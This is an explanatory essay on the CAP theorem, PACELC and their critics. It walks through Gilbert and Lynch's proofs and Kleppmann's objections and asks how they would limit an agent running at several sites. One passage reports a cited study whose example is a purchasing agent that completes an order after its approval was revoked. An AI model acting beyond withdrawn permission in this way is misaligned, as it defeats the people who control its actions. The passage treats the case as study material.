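# The CAP theorem, PACELC and their critics: what they imply for very large agents

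## What are consistency, availability and partition, and how can they describe an agent?

The CAP theorem is a result about distributed systems, in which machines work together by sending each other messages. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Under the theorem, once a fault has cut a system into parts that cannot reach each other, the system cannot both answer every request and keep a single up-to-date record. PACELC, a later formulation by the computer scientist Daniel Abadi, also covers the times when every link works. Distant copies of a record take time to agree, so designers have to trade agreement against speed. The name abbreviates the full rule, which is that if there is a Partition, designers trade Availability against Consistency; Else, they trade Latency against Consistency.

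The CAP theorem and PACELC both concern databases. An agent, meaning a system that keeps beliefs, goals and plans and acts on them, may also run in several places at once. If those places are far apart, a change to its beliefs, goals or plans in one place takes time to reach the others, and during a fault it may not reach them at all. Few writers have asked whether the two results limit such an agent as they limit a database, and the question is hard to understand without knowing the database terms.

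### Copies, messages and delay

A site is a part of the system that can compute and act by itself, usually called a node in database papers. The shared state is whatever more than one site uses and may change, and a replica is one site's local copy of it. A read consults the shared state, and a write changes it. Sites have no common memory, so a write at one site reaches the others only by message. The network delay, *d*, is the time a message takes.

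The reasons for keeping several copies of data have changed little since *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases* (Johnson and Thomas, 1975) set them out for the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. Every site that handled logins kept its own copy of the user database. If one machine crashed, another copy was still available, and a nearby copy answered sooner than a distant one. But because messages take time, nobody can guarantee that all copies are identical at every moment. Johnson and Thomas settled for a weaker guarantee, that all copies of an entry end up the same if changes to it stop and every site has had time to hear from every other. Engineers now call this eventual consistency.

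### Consistency

The C in the proved theorem is a much stricter standard, linearizability, also called atomic consistency. Gilbert and Lynch proved the theorem in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Their definition requires a single order of all reads and writes, with each appearing to happen at one instant. To its users, the system must look like one machine that handles requests one at a time. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) gives the working version of the rule: once a write has finished, or any read has returned the new value, every later read must return that value until another write replaces it.

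Kleppmann's blog post *Please stop calling databases CP or AP* (2015) has an example with one write and two reads. Alice and Bob sit in the same room, each with a phone, waiting for the result of the 2014 football World Cup final. With clock times added to make the order plain, it runs like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A write begins: the final score replaces "still playing" |
| 2 s | Alice reloads the page |
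| 3 s | Alice's phone shows the final score, and she tells Bob |
| 4 s | Bob reloads; his request goes to a replica that lags behind |
| 5 s | Bob's phone shows "still playing" |
| 6 s | The write reaches the last replica and ends |

For this history to be linearizable, each operation must take effect at some instant between its beginning and its end. Alice saw the score, so the write must have taken effect before her read, which took effect by second 3. Bob did not see it, so the write must have taken effect after his read, which took effect at second 4 or later. No instant satisfies both conditions, so the history is not linearizable, even though the write was still spreading when Bob looked. If they had reloaded at the same moment, different answers would have been acceptable, because either read could have come first. Bob noticed the fault only because Alice spoke, but it would have existed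 even if she had said nothing. Kleppmann points out that a database's builders cannot know which users will talk to each other outside it, so a system that promises linearizability has to behave as if there were one copy for everybody.

Two standards lie between this one and eventual consistency. Under sequential consistency, all sites see the same order of operations, which keeps each site's own operations in sequence but need not match real time. Alice and Bob's case is allowed, because putting Bob's read first, then the write, then Alice's read leaves each site's own sequence intact. Under causal consistency, no site sees an effect before its cause, so a reply never appears before the message it answers, but different sites may see unrelated changes in different orders. The case is allowed here too, because Alice spoke to Bob in person and the database has no record that his read was related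 to hers.

Eventual consistency gives Bob the right score on some later reload, but in general it guarantees less than its name suggests. In the scheme that Johnson and Thomas designed, each change carried a timestamp and every site kept the change with the latest one. They noted that if two sites' clocks disagree, a user can set a value at one site, later set a new value at another, and find that all the copies have settled on the old value.

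### Availability and partition

Gilbert and Lynch call a system available if every request received by a working site eventually gets an answer. The definition covers even a working site that can reach no other, but it sets no deadline. Kleppmann objects that a service which takes a week to respond might as well be down. Engineers use the word differently, for the share of requests that get a successful answer in time (99.9 per cent within a second, say). A system can fail the theorem's test and still do very well on the engineers' measure. From here on, availability has the theorem's sense unless otherwise noted.

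A partition is a failure that splits the sites into groups that cannot exchange messages. Every site keeps running, and messages within a group still get through. A partition differs from a crash because a crashed site doesn't have to answer anyone, while a site cut off by a partition still has users to serve. In Gilbert and Lynch's model, the network may lose any number of messages, and even a single lost message counts as a very short partition.

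### Where CAP came from

Engineers knew about the problem long before it had a name. Johnson and Thomas considered a database in which a process must lock an entry before changing it, and asked what happens when the network has split and processes on both sides want the same lock. Both could get it, which defeats the purpose of a lock. Both could wait for the partition to end, "which may take arbitrarily long". Or a central site could decide, and the others would then depend on it for every change. That passage contains most of the later argument, but not the proof. Kleppmann also lists a 1979 IBM report among the early statements, and thinks the field rediscovered the trade-off around 2000, when commercial websites began to need both wide geographic spread and very little downtime.

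Armando Fox and Eric Brewer named the CAP principle in a 1999 paper. Brewer, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the search-engine company Inktomi, made it famous with a July 2000 keynote at PODC, the main academic conference on the theory of distributed computing. In his slides, *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (Brewer, 2000), he wrote that you can have "at most two of these properties for any shared-data system", and he gave examples of each choice. A single-site database gives up partition tolerance. Protocols that need a majority of sites to agree give up availability, because they shut out the minority side. The domain name system, which turns web names into network addresses, gives up consistency. Brewer thought a cluster of machines in one place could have both consistency and availability, though with difficulty, and that a database spread over a wide area could not. He also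 saw the choice as a spectrum and thought one company could use several points on it, as Inktomi did by holding its user profiles and revenue logs to strict standards and relaxing them elsewhere.

The slide called the claim a theorem, although it had not yet been proved. The abstract of *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* describes the talk's ideas as "not (yet) provable principles" and offers them as ways to think about design. Gilbert and Lynch called the claim a conjecture and proved a version of it in 2002, using the definitions of consistency and availability given above. Fox and Brewer had used slightly different definitions, and some later disputes over CAP stem from the difference.

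### From a database to an agent

To apply any of this to an agent, each database term needs a counterpart.

| Database | Agent |
|---|---|
| Node | A site: a part of the agent that can compute and act by itself |
| Data item | A belief, goal, plan or record that several sites use |
| Write | A change to that belief, goal or plan |
| Read | Consulting it before acting |
| Request | An occasion to act |
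| Response | The act, or a decision on the merits not to act |

Under this mapping, an agent is coherent if its sites act as if they were all using a single copy of the shared state. "Come back later" does not count as a response, because it postpones the decision.

Applying these terms to an agent is an assumption. Gilbert and Lynch proved their theorem for a data object that machines read and write, and their proof does not justify replacing "value" with "belief". There is still a fair argument for doing so. The proof depends on what information can reach a node, not on what the data are about or who owns the machines. A part of an agent that has only its own memory and the messages it receives is in the same position as a node.

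*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for teams of AI agents. It matches them to distributed systems on four properties: each member works from its own local context, members exchange messages, they work at the same time, and any of them may fail. The paper also notes that the match is loose in places. Language models communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and they can fail by misunderstanding what something means, a fault that the classical models of crashed machines and lost messages leave out. Treating one agent at several sites the same way is a further step, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, since the four properties do not depend on whether the members count as one agent or many. Even for teams, nobody has yet formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share,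 according to *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026).

The more a mental state resembles a record or a commitment, the more safely the theorem applies to it. The theorem concerns a single register, a slot that holds one value until a write replaces it. "Our offer stands" is like that. A suspicion that some customer is unreliable is less so, because it may build up over weeks, come in degrees and depend on many other beliefs, with no single moment that counts as the write.

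Reading is the other weak point. A database read ends when the value comes back, but an agent can receive a value and then not use it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a purchasing agent that is notified that its approval has been revoked and completes the order anyway. The researchers collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run met its duty and the other violated it. When they deleted certain evidence from the records, such as whether a message had been received or whether an action had depended on it, the two runs looked identical in 328 of the pairs. A correct shared record is therefore poor evidence that anyone acted on it. In the mapping, "read" has to mean an idealised act in which the agent consults the record and lets it govern what it does next. This idealisation seems harmless for a result about limits, because if an agent that always heeds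 its records cannot guarantee coherence, one that sometimes ignores them will hardly do better.

### East and West

For example, an agent that sells something might run at two sites, East and West, each with a replica of the record "our offer stands". East learns that costs have risen and withdraws the offer by writing "withdrawn" to its own replica. It sends West a message and counts the change as made. A customer then asks West to sign.

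East has recorded that the offer is withdrawn, and West must read the offer's status before responding to the customer's request. If East's message has arrived, West reads "withdrawn" and declines. If the message is still on its way, West reads "our offer stands" and signs. This can happen even when the network is working perfectly. West's stale read breaks linearizability because East had finished its write before West read. Bob's read also broke linearizability, but the reason was more complicated, since the write was still spreading and Alice's phone had already shown the new value. The agent has now entered a contract it had already decided against, although each site acted correctly according to its own records.

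Suppose instead that the link is down. West can sign based on its replica, in which case the agent is available but may be incoherent. Or West can keep the customer waiting until the link returns, in which case the agent stays coherent but is unavailable in Gilbert and Lynch's sense, even though West is working. Johnson and Thomas's remaining option was to put one site in charge. If East alone decides about offers, West must still wait for East. But a customer who can reach East directly loses little, so availability in the engineers' sense may hardly suffer.

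If East had kept the withdrawal pending until West confirmed it, instead of counting it as made at once, West's signature would not have violated linearizability. Linearizability allows a read that overlaps a write to return the old value, as long as no earlier read has returned the new one. But East's decision to withdraw is also a request, and it would have gone unanswered for as long as the link was down, so East would have had to wait instead of West.

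## What did Gilbert and Lynch prove?

With the link down, West could sign on an old record or keep its customer waiting. Gilbert and Lynch proved that no design avoids this choice, even if West asks a third site, repeats its question a thousand times, or uses what it knows of East to work out what East has probably decided. Their short 2002 paper presents two impossibility theorems, a corollary that is in some ways more troublesome than either, and a weaker kind of consistency that a system can achieve.

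### The model

Gilbert and Lynch start from the asynchronous network model, in which nodes have no clocks and a message may take any length of time to arrive. A node decides what to do from the messages it has received and its own computation. The network may lose messages, but nodes do not crash, so every node must answer its users' requests. The model does not limit how much a node can compute, so when the proof is applied to agents, making a site more intelligent does not help it avoid the result.

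The system has to provide one data object that users can read and write, and it has to be both linearizable and available. Brewer had asked only that almost every request get an answer, but Gilbert and Lynch require, for simplicity, that every request get one. They remark that a probabilistic version would not change the result when arbitrary failures can occur. Brewer had said in his talk that a partition around a single node is irrelevant, since it amounts to that node failing. Gilbert and Lynch reply that their results stay the same if every group separated by the partition has more than one node.

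The theorem is about "fair executions". An execution, or run, is one complete history of requests, messages and steps. In her research memoir, *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) explains that fairness means the separate parts of a system keep taking steps independently. A run in which West never answers because its processor never gets a turn is therefore no evidence either way.

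By Theorem 1, no algorithm for a read/write object in the asynchronous model guarantees both availability and linearizability in all fair runs, including those in which the network loses messages.

### The proof, with East and West

The proof takes any algorithm claimed to have both properties and constructs a run in which it fails. The record begins as "our offer stands", and the network loses every message between East and West throughout the run.

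1. *Write only.* East writes "withdrawn", and nobody asks West anything. By availability the write finishes, although East hears nothing from West.
2. *Read only.* Nobody writes. A customer comes to West, and West reads the record. By availability the read returns a value, and by linearizability that value is "our offer stands", since there has been no write.
3. *Both.* East's write happens as in the write-only run. After it has finished, the customer comes to West. West has the same request in front of it as in the read-only run, and it has again heard nothing from East. It is in exactly the same position, so it does the same thing and returns "our offer stands".
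4. The write had finished before the read began, so a linearizable system would have returned "withdrawn". The algorithm fails in this run, and since nothing was assumed about how it works, every algorithm fails in some such run.

The three escapes from the beginning of the section fail for different reasons. A third site doesn't help because it lies on one side of the break or the other, and the proof works for any two groups, however many sites each contains. Repeating the question doesn't help because the network may lose the repeats as well. If West guesses "withdrawn", it is right in the run with both requests, but it gives the same answer in the read-only run, where nobody has withdrawn anything.

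This last point limits what the theorem can be used to claim about an agent, assuming that the agent's parts can be treated as nodes. If West understands East very well, it may guess correctly nearly every time. Gilbert and Lynch prove only that it cannot be right in every run. Running the same program at both sites does not restore the guarantee as long as East can learn something that West has not, as it did with the rise in costs.

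The proof uses availability twice, first to require East to finish its write without hearing from West, and then to require West to finish its read without hearing from East. If either may wait, the contradiction disappears. Kleppmann objects here that a system may wait and still count as available, as long as every partition eventually ends.

*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, which Gilbert and Lynch published in 2012, gives a second version of the argument, in which a write has certainly happened. A break separates one server from all the others. The lone server has accepted either the value *v*₁ or the value *v*₂, and a read then reaches one of the others. However long that server waits, it cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must either risk returning the wrong value or never answer. In the example, West might be sure that East has changed the offer but not know whether East withdrew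 it or doubled the price. This version also shows that the larger side of a break is not necessarily safe, because even a thousand sites in perfect contact with one another cannot guarantee a correct answer if the one missing site was free to change the record.

### A late message looks like a lost one

Under Corollary 1.1, no algorithm in the asynchronous model can guarantee an answer to every request in all fair runs and also guarantee linearizability in the fair runs where every message arrives. This rules out a compromise that engineers might accept if partitions are rare, in which the system is linearizable while the network works and gives stale answers only while messages are being lost.

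The proof starts with an algorithm that always answers. By Theorem 1, it gives a wrong answer in some run, after finitely many steps. Up to that point, West has not received certain messages, but they could be late rather than lost. The run can therefore continue from there so that they all arrive. This new run is fair and loses no messages, but it still contains the wrong answer.

The construction is even more direct with East and West. East sends West the message "withdrawn", which takes an hour to arrive. After half an hour, the customer asks West to sign the contract. West has to answer, and it signs. When the message arrives, the contract already exists, even though the link was never down.

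So a system without clocks must choose between answering and staying linearizable even when there is no partition. West cannot follow a rule such as "use the local copy only if the link has failed", because it cannot tell whether the link has failed. A system that answers during a partition may therefore also answer wrongly at other times.

### Any two of the three

Gilbert and Lynch also show that a system can have any two of the three properties. The simplest examples are useless in practice. A system that ignores every request is consistent, and one that answers every request with the initial value is available. An agent could match the first by never acting, and the second by following its original plan regardless of what its sites learned later. For each pair, the paper describes a more useful system.

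Gilbert and Lynch use a central node to provide consistency and partition tolerance. It holds the value, the other nodes forward each request to it, and a user gets an answer only after the central node has replied. If messages stop getting through, users at the other nodes wait. If every message arrives, every request gets an answer, unlike in a system that stays consistent by never replying. This is the arrangement in which East alone decides about offers.

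Many databases get the same kind of guarantee from a quorum, a set of sites whose agreement is enough to go ahead. Kleppmann describes the best-known example, an algorithm by Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev in which each operation waits for replies from a majority of sites. Any two majorities share at least one site, so a read always reaches a site that took part in the latest completed write. If a partition splits five sites into three and two, the three carry on and the two wait. Unlike a system that depends on a central node, this one keeps working when any single site is missing. Google's Chubby, which other Google systems use for locks and small files, also puts consistency first. Gilbert and Lynch report that it would become unavailable if its servers were partitioned, but they think the design suits it because each group of servers normally sits in one data centre, where communication is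 fast and reliable.

If there are no partitions, the same central-node algorithm provides both consistency and availability. That assumption may be reasonable for machines in one building.

The paper's example of a system with availability and partition tolerance is web caching, in which servers near the users keep copies of pages and send them out without checking whether they are current. The 2012 article explains that this suits the companies that do it because a slightly old page does little harm and people are impatient when pages load slowly. An agent designed this way would have sites that always act on their own copies. This is right where acting on outdated information does less harm than acting late, which is not the case for contracts.

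### Clocks and a deadline

Real machines have clocks, and their operators usually have some idea how long a message should take. Gilbert and Lynch therefore turn to a second model, which they call partially synchronous. Every node has a clock. The clocks may show different times, but they run at the same rate, so a node can use its clock as a stopwatch. Every message either arrives within a known time, *t*<sub>msg</sub>, or never arrives. A node deals with each message it receives within another known time, *t*<sub>local</sub>. (The term also covers weaker assumptions. In the simplest model that Lynch describes from earlier work, message delays are bounded only after some point in the run.)

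Theorem 2 is the same impossibility in this model, provided that the network can still lose messages. The old proof needs one change because West now has a clock. In the read-only run the customer came at the start, but in the run with both requests the customer came after East's write, so West might behave differently in the two. The read-only run therefore has to begin with an idle period at least as long as East's write. Suppose the write takes ten seconds. In the new read-only run, nothing happens for ten seconds, and then the customer comes to West. When this run is combined with the write-only run, West has the same clock reading and the same request as in the read-only run, and it still receives no messages from East. It therefore returns the old value, even though East's write has finished.

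Even if West detects with a timeout that the link is down, it cannot distinguish the two runs, because the link is down in both. It still has no information about what East did.

Corollary 1.1, on the other hand, does not carry over. The time-out protocol that Gilbert and Lynch give to show this is the central-node system with a deadline. A node sends its request to the centre and starts its stopwatch. The request takes at most *t*<sub>msg</sub> to get there, the centre takes at most *t*<sub>local</sub> to deal with it, and the reply takes at most *t*<sub>msg</sub> to return. The node therefore waits

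2 × *t*<sub>msg</sub> + *t*<sub>local</sub>

and if no reply has come by then, a message has certainly gone missing. With four seconds for a message and one for processing, the wait is nine seconds. After that the node answers anyway: it gives a reader the best value it has, and it tells a writer that the write is done. Those answers may be wrong. But in a run where every message arrives, the reply always beats the deadline, so every operation goes through the centre and the whole run is linearizable. The hour-long message that defeated West earlier cannot occur in this model, because a message that takes longer than *t*<sub>msg</sub> does not exist.

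The known limit on message delay matters more here than the clock. Kleppmann proves a version of the corollary for processes that have clocks and can time out but whose messages may take any length of time. The impossibility holds again because a process cannot know how long to wait for a message.

| What the sites have | Always answer, and be linearizable in every run | Always answer, and be linearizable in runs where every message arrives |
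|---|---|---|
| No clocks, no limit on delay | Impossible (Theorem 1) | Impossible (Corollary 1.1) |
| Clocks, no limit on delay | Impossible | Impossible (Kleppmann's version) |
| Clocks at the same rate, known limit on delay | Impossible (Theorem 2) | Possible, with the time-out protocol |

The result in the bottom right-hand cell is useful only to the extent that the limit on message delay holds. Kleppmann notes that many networks, including Ethernet and the internet, have no such guaranteed limit. If a message takes longer than *t*<sub>msg</sub>, West will mistake a slow link for a dead one and sign the withdrawn offer. Setting the limit very high makes that mistake rarer, but each customer who arrives during a real partition then waits longer.

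### How long stale answers can last

The time-out protocol gives no promise about what happens after a message has gone missing. In principle, a site could return old values long after the link had recovered. Gilbert and Lynch close this gap with a condition that they call *t*-connected consistency. If the network loses nothing, the run has to be linearizable. If it does lose messages, there must be some way of ordering the operations that meets four criteria:

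1. The order places every write relative to every other write, and every read relative to the writes.
2. Each read returns the value of the write just before it, or the initial value if there is none.
3. Operations at any one site keep the sequence in which that site received them.
4. If one operation finishes, then more than *t* passes without a lost message, and then another operation begins, the later one does not come before the earlier one in the order.

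The fourth criterion introduces the time limit. Under linearizability, the later operation could never be ordered first, whatever the network did in between.

Their algorithm for this builds on the time-out protocol. The central node numbers writes in the order they arrive and periodically broadcasts the latest value with its number. A site that cannot reach the centre answers a reader with the highest-numbered value it has received from there. If it cannot get a write through, it tells the user that the write is done and keeps resending it until the centre confirms. The time *t* must be long enough for a write to reach the centre and get its number, and for one broadcast to reach every site.

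Suppose East is the centre and *t* is two minutes. The link fails at noon. East withdraws the offer at 12:10, but West goes on signing contracts. The link recovers at 1:00, and if no more messages are lost, no read that West begins after 1:02 can return the old offer. The agent is assured that the confusion will end soon after communication resumes, but West has still signed fifty minutes' worth of unwanted contracts.

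There is no guarantee that the better decision wins. Suppose West had cut the price at 12:05 and its message to East had been lost. West keeps resending the message, and it arrives at 1:00. East's withdrawal already has its number, so the price cut gets a later one. By 1:02 both sites agree that the offer stands at the lower price, although East withdrew it after West made the cut. The fourth criterion permits this because there was no unbroken period of good communication between the two decisions.

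The same case brings out what looks like a slip in the paper. At 12:06 West reads the record, having cut the price a minute earlier. It cannot reach East, so the algorithm returns the highest-numbered value that East has sent, which is the old price. Under the third criterion the read must come after West's own write, and under the second it must then return the new price or a later value. Gilbert and Lynch consider the third criterion clearly satisfied because the algorithm handles requests in the order received, but that does not seem to be enough. The repair looks easy. Each site would keep its own latest write and return it until the centre has sent back something at least as recent. Neither theorem nor the corollary depends on this. In an agent, though, it would be stranger for a site to lose its own last decision than to be behind on another site's.

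### One record and a worst case

Strictly, the theorem applies to a single record that several sites can read and change. A record that nobody can change falls outside it, because the sites need no coordination to serve it. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns π to a hundred decimal places. By the same reasoning, a goal that every site holds and none may revise would also fall outside the theorem, which would then apply only to beliefs and plans that can change.

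Many things an agent would want its sites to do together are harder than keeping one record. Agreeing on one plan out of several proposals, for instance, is an example of what computer scientists call consensus. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash, whether or not there is a partition. A majority system can still keep a linearizable record if one process crashes and there is no partition. Gilbert and Lynch point out that because consensus is harder, their theorem also rules it out during partitions, but that neither their theorem nor the 1985 result directly implies the other.

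The 2002 proof also depends on real time. West's answer is wrong only because East's write ended before West's read began. Sequential consistency would allow that answer, as it allowed Bob's out-of-date football score. Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025), in *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*, show that sequential consistency still cannot be guaranteed when no messages pass and both sites must answer. Suppose the agent owns one truck, and each site keeps a record of whether it has promised the truck to a customer. Each site enters its own promise and then checks the other's record. With no messages passing, each finds that the other has promised nothing. No single order of the four operations produces that result. East's check must come before West's promise, which comes before West's check. West's check must come before East's promise, which comes before East's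 check, so the order is circular. The truck is promised to two customers, and the error does not depend on real time.

Attiya and her co-authors also characterise the guarantees that a system can keep while every site answers immediately from the information it has. Roughly, these are the guarantees, such as causal consistency, that never require a single order for operations that happened independently. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, draws a boundary in a different way, by asking whether separated participants' answers can always be reconciled once their information is combined. East's "done" and West's "our offer stands" cannot be reconciled if the write finished first. Votes cast on opposite sides of a partition never conflict, because each voter casts only their own ballot. Hellerstein remarks of CAP and a related theorem that "the folklore outgrew the proofs", which is fair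 for CAP. People cite it as a general law of distributed systems, but Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 for only one kind of object and one standard of consistency.

It is also a result about the worst case. Every algorithm that always answers has at least one run in which it gives a wrong answer, but the theorem doesn't cover how often such runs occur. If East changes nothing while the link is down, West's copy stays correct and so do its answers. If no customer comes to West, it doesn't matter how old its copy is. An agent whose shared state changes once a year could act from local copies through many partitions and never contradict itself.

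*Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers* (Nataf and Moses, 2026) proves that linearizability in an asynchronous system requires communication in every run, not only the bad ones. If a register is to survive the crash of up to *f* processes, each operation must complete a round trip of messages with more than *f* processes before finishing. The reason is close to the one behind Theorem 1. If no chain of messages connects two operations at different sites, either could have happened much later without any process being able to tell, so the system cannot guarantee that it respects their order. Much of the traffic therefore carries no new data. Even a site that only reads the record typically has to let others know that it did, so that no later read returns an older value.

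## What does the theorem leave out, and which criticisms hold?

Few people who cite the CAP theorem have in mind what the 2002 proof covers, which is a single register and a guarantee that fails in the worst case. Most mean the slogan "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two". Most critics attack that slogan, or the designs that programmers have defended with it, and leave the proof alone. Kleppmann is the main exception, because he also examined the definitions and the proofs. Anyone applying the theorem to an agent can drop a bad slogan, but a fault in the proof would affect every new use of the theorem.

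### Nobody chooses whether the network breaks

*You Can’t Sacrifice Partition Tolerance* (Hale, 2010) argues that a system of several machines cannot do without partition tolerance, because that would require a network that never drops or delays a message and machines that never die, and neither exists. This rules out CA, one of the three kinds of system the slogan seems to offer designers, along with CP and AP, each named after the letters it keeps. By 2010 several makers of distributed databases were advertising their products as CA, which Hale took as a sign that they had not understood the theorem.

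His main point is right, because consistency and availability are promises that a designer makes, whereas a partition is something that happens to the system. A University of Washington lecturer asks in the course notes *The CAP theorem* how a CA system could differ from a CP system, since both give up availability during a partition. Kleppmann found one answer in the literature, where some writers reserve "CA" for systems that fail badly in a partition because their designers assumed there would hardly ever be one. When a partition does occur, such a system may do anything, including staying silent after the link has recovered or deleting data, so "available" is an odd name for it.

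The usual repair is to restate the theorem as a conditional: if there is a partition, a system cannot have both consistency and availability. *The Theorem That Will Not Go Away* (The Paper Trail, 2010) also prefers this reading, but argues that Hale overstated his case. A system can keep both properties on an imperfect network if its designer can be sure that the particular pattern of failures that defeats it never occurs. Suppose East changes its offers only on Sundays and West sees customers only on weekdays. A link that always works on Sundays is then enough, however often it breaks during the week. But this requires knowing in advance when each site will read and write, which is hard for an agent that has to react to events.

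In 2012 Brewer himself called the slogan "two of three" misleading. His article appeared in *IEEE Computer*, which gave most of an issue that year to CAP, with other articles by Gilbert and Lynch and by Daniel Abadi (Abadi's blog, DBMS Musings, 2012). Brewer had wanted to start a discussion about trade-offs in 2000, and Kleppmann grants that he succeeded. But Brewer pointed out that partitions are rare, and that without one a designer has little reason to sacrifice consistency or availability. During a partition, the system can make different choices for different operations, data and users.

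### Stale answers on a good day

Abadi argues that CAP forces a choice between consistency and availability only while a partition lasts. It therefore cannot explain why many databases give out-of-date answers every day over a working network, although people often cite it as the reason. The Washington notes similarly observe that systems that give up availability usually do so only during a partition, while systems that give up consistency usually do so all the time. The lecturer attributes this to speed, since checking with distant replicas requires a long round trip. PACELC adds this trade-off between consistency and speed to CAP.

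Yahoo's database PNUTS is a good test of Abadi's view. According to Abadi's account, which Brooker quotes in his 2014 post *CAP and PACELC*, PNUTS gives up some consistency in normal operation to answer faster. During a partition, it gives up availability rather than more consistency. If its designers had weakened consistency because of partitions, one would expect the opposite.

Abadi's reply needs one qualification. Corollary 1.1, which The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* calls perhaps surprising, gives the theorem some bearing even when nothing breaks, if message delay has no known limit. But the corollary covers only a narrow case. If West waits up to a minute for East before answering, it applies only when a message takes longer than a minute. A database that never waits gives stale answers far more often than the corollary requires, so its makers need another justification for not waiting.

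### What people mean by the three words

Brewer also described all three properties as matters of degree, with availability running from 0 to 100 per cent. Kleppmann points out that this contradicts the proved theorem, in which an algorithm either has a property or lacks it.

Engineers use "availability" to mean a system's measured uptime. Kleppmann thinks it makes no sense to call a piece of software available in this sense, because nobody knows its uptime until it has run for a while. Gilbert and Lynch define availability as a property of the algorithm that must hold in every possible run. Fox and Brewer's 1999 paper used another definition, under which data are highly available if a given user can always reach some replica.

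The difference between this definition and Gilbert and Lynch's matters for an agent with, say, a hundred sites. Fox and Brewer's wording suggests that the agent is available if whoever needs a decision can get one somewhere. Under Gilbert and Lynch's definition, the agent is unavailable as soon as one isolated site keeps somebody waiting. If the theorem applies to agents at all, it supports the claim that some part of a divided agent must either wait or risk a mistake, but not that the whole agent must stop.

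The meaning of consistency has also shifted, from Fox and Brewer's one-copy serializability to linearizability. One-copy serializability requires groups of operations on several records to behave as if they ran one group at a time on a single copy. Linearizability concerns single operations on one record and, unlike serializability, requires answers to be up to date. Kleppmann treats the difference as fairly small, since both standards need the sites to coordinate.

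He would say that an algorithm assumes partitions may occur, rather than that it "provides partition tolerance". This is clearer because every proof about a distributed system starts from assumptions about which faults can occur, and a partition is one such fault. Gilbert and Lynch similarly treat partition tolerance as a statement about the underlying network in their 2012 article.

In his blog post, Kleppmann checks whether the labels CP and AP fit real products. ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate with one another, can be CP, AP or neither, depending on the operation and the settings, although it is known as a clear case of CP. By default, each ZooKeeper server answers reads from its own copy, which may be behind, so reads are not linearizable. Writes need a majority of the servers, so servers on the minority side of a partition cannot process them, and the service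 is not available either. Sending a "sync" command first makes reads linearizable but slower. An optional read-only mode lets minority servers keep answering reads, which makes those reads available in the theorem's sense.

Many ordinary databases also fit neither the CP nor the AP label. In the standard arrangement, one copy, the leader, accepts all the writes, and the others follow a little behind. A client that cannot reach the leader cannot write, and a client that reads from a follower may get old data. Kleppmann concludes that the labels are wrong, not that these are bad systems. ZooKeeper, for example, applies writes in the same order on all its servers and guarantees causal consistency, which is far more than most products labeled AP offer.

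This criticism doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it does invalidate much of what people have inferred from it. The proof applies only to its own definitions of consistency and availability, so anyone who uses different ones can't cite it. As Kleppmann remarks, changing the definitions doesn't make impossible things possible either. Arguments that use the new definitions, including those about agents, have to be made from the beginning.

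### Kleppmann's objections to the proof

In their 2012 article, Gilbert and Lynch treat CAP as one case of a more general conflict between safety and liveness properties. Consistency is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, and availability is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A safety property can fail at a definite moment, as when West signs the withdrawn offer, but a liveness property cannot, because the good thing may still happen.

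Kleppmann's main objection starts from the fact that availability has no deadline, so a system may respond to a partition by waiting. If every partition eventually ends and the sites keep resending their messages, the wait ends too, and the answer is both correct and, by definition, available. The majority algorithm of Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev works this way. The proof therefore holds only if some partitions never end. Kleppmann thinks that in most real networks they do end, because somebody repairs the fault after seconds or hours.

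Gilbert and Lynch can accept all of this. They state in their 2012 article that the network may lose some messages forever, and add that in most real systems a sufficiently late response is as bad as none. If West may wait as long as the break lasts, the agent still counts as "available" but gains nothing else. A customer who comes on the first day of a three-week break waits three weeks. So Kleppmann has exposed an assumption in the proof without showing that the proof is wrong. The assumption may also be less far-fetched for an agent than for a company's servers. A space probe with a dead antenna can go on working and making decisions with no prospect of repair.

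Kleppmann also finds a loophole in Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability, which requires answers only from nodes that have not failed. An algorithm could crash every node, or every node on the smaller side of a permanent break in the network, and no working node would be left with an unanswered request. This seems to be a fault in the wording more than in the result. If a failure is something that happens to a node, not something the algorithm chooses, then a site that shuts itself down on purpose is refusing requests. Kleppmann closes the loophole in his own version by assuming that processes never crash. An agent's designer might still want sites to shut down when they lose contact, because a silent site cannot contradict the others, but the agent would then be unavailable at those sites in practice, even if it met the formal definition.

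His objection about eventual consistency is a more serious challenge to the usual understanding of CAP. The theorem as stated does not show, as programmers often think, that a system which must keep answering can have eventual consistency but not linearizability. If a partition never ends, the system can have neither, because news of East's withdrawal never reaches West and the two copies never agree. If partitions always end, it can have either, because it may wait for them to end before answering.

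To recover the distinction, Kleppmann looks separately at runs in which every message gets through in the end. He calls these runs loss-free, however long the messages take and however often the sites have to resend them. His model is the one with clocks and no limit on delay, and its links may also lose messages forever. He considers only algorithms that finish every operation in finite time, and he proves three statements about them:

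- **Assertion 1:** every such algorithm has a loss-free run that is not linearizable.
- **Corollary 2:** no such algorithm is therefore linearizable in all loss-free runs (his version of Corollary 1.1).
- **Assertion 3:** no such algorithm is eventually consistent in all runs.

In the run behind Assertion 1, as with the message that took an hour, the network delivers everything only after West has read the record. In the run behind Assertion 3, the network loses every message, so West keeps reading without ever seeing what East wrote.

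| What the algorithm promises, besides always answering | In every run | In every loss-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Impossible | Impossible (Corollary 2) |
| Eventual consistency | Impossible (Assertion 3) | Possible |

To meet the guarantee in the last cell, each site only needs to keep a copy and send every write to all the others. Kleppmann calls this kind of guarantee opportunistic. A run *E* has the opportunistic version of a property *P* if *E* has *P* or some message in *E* never arrives.

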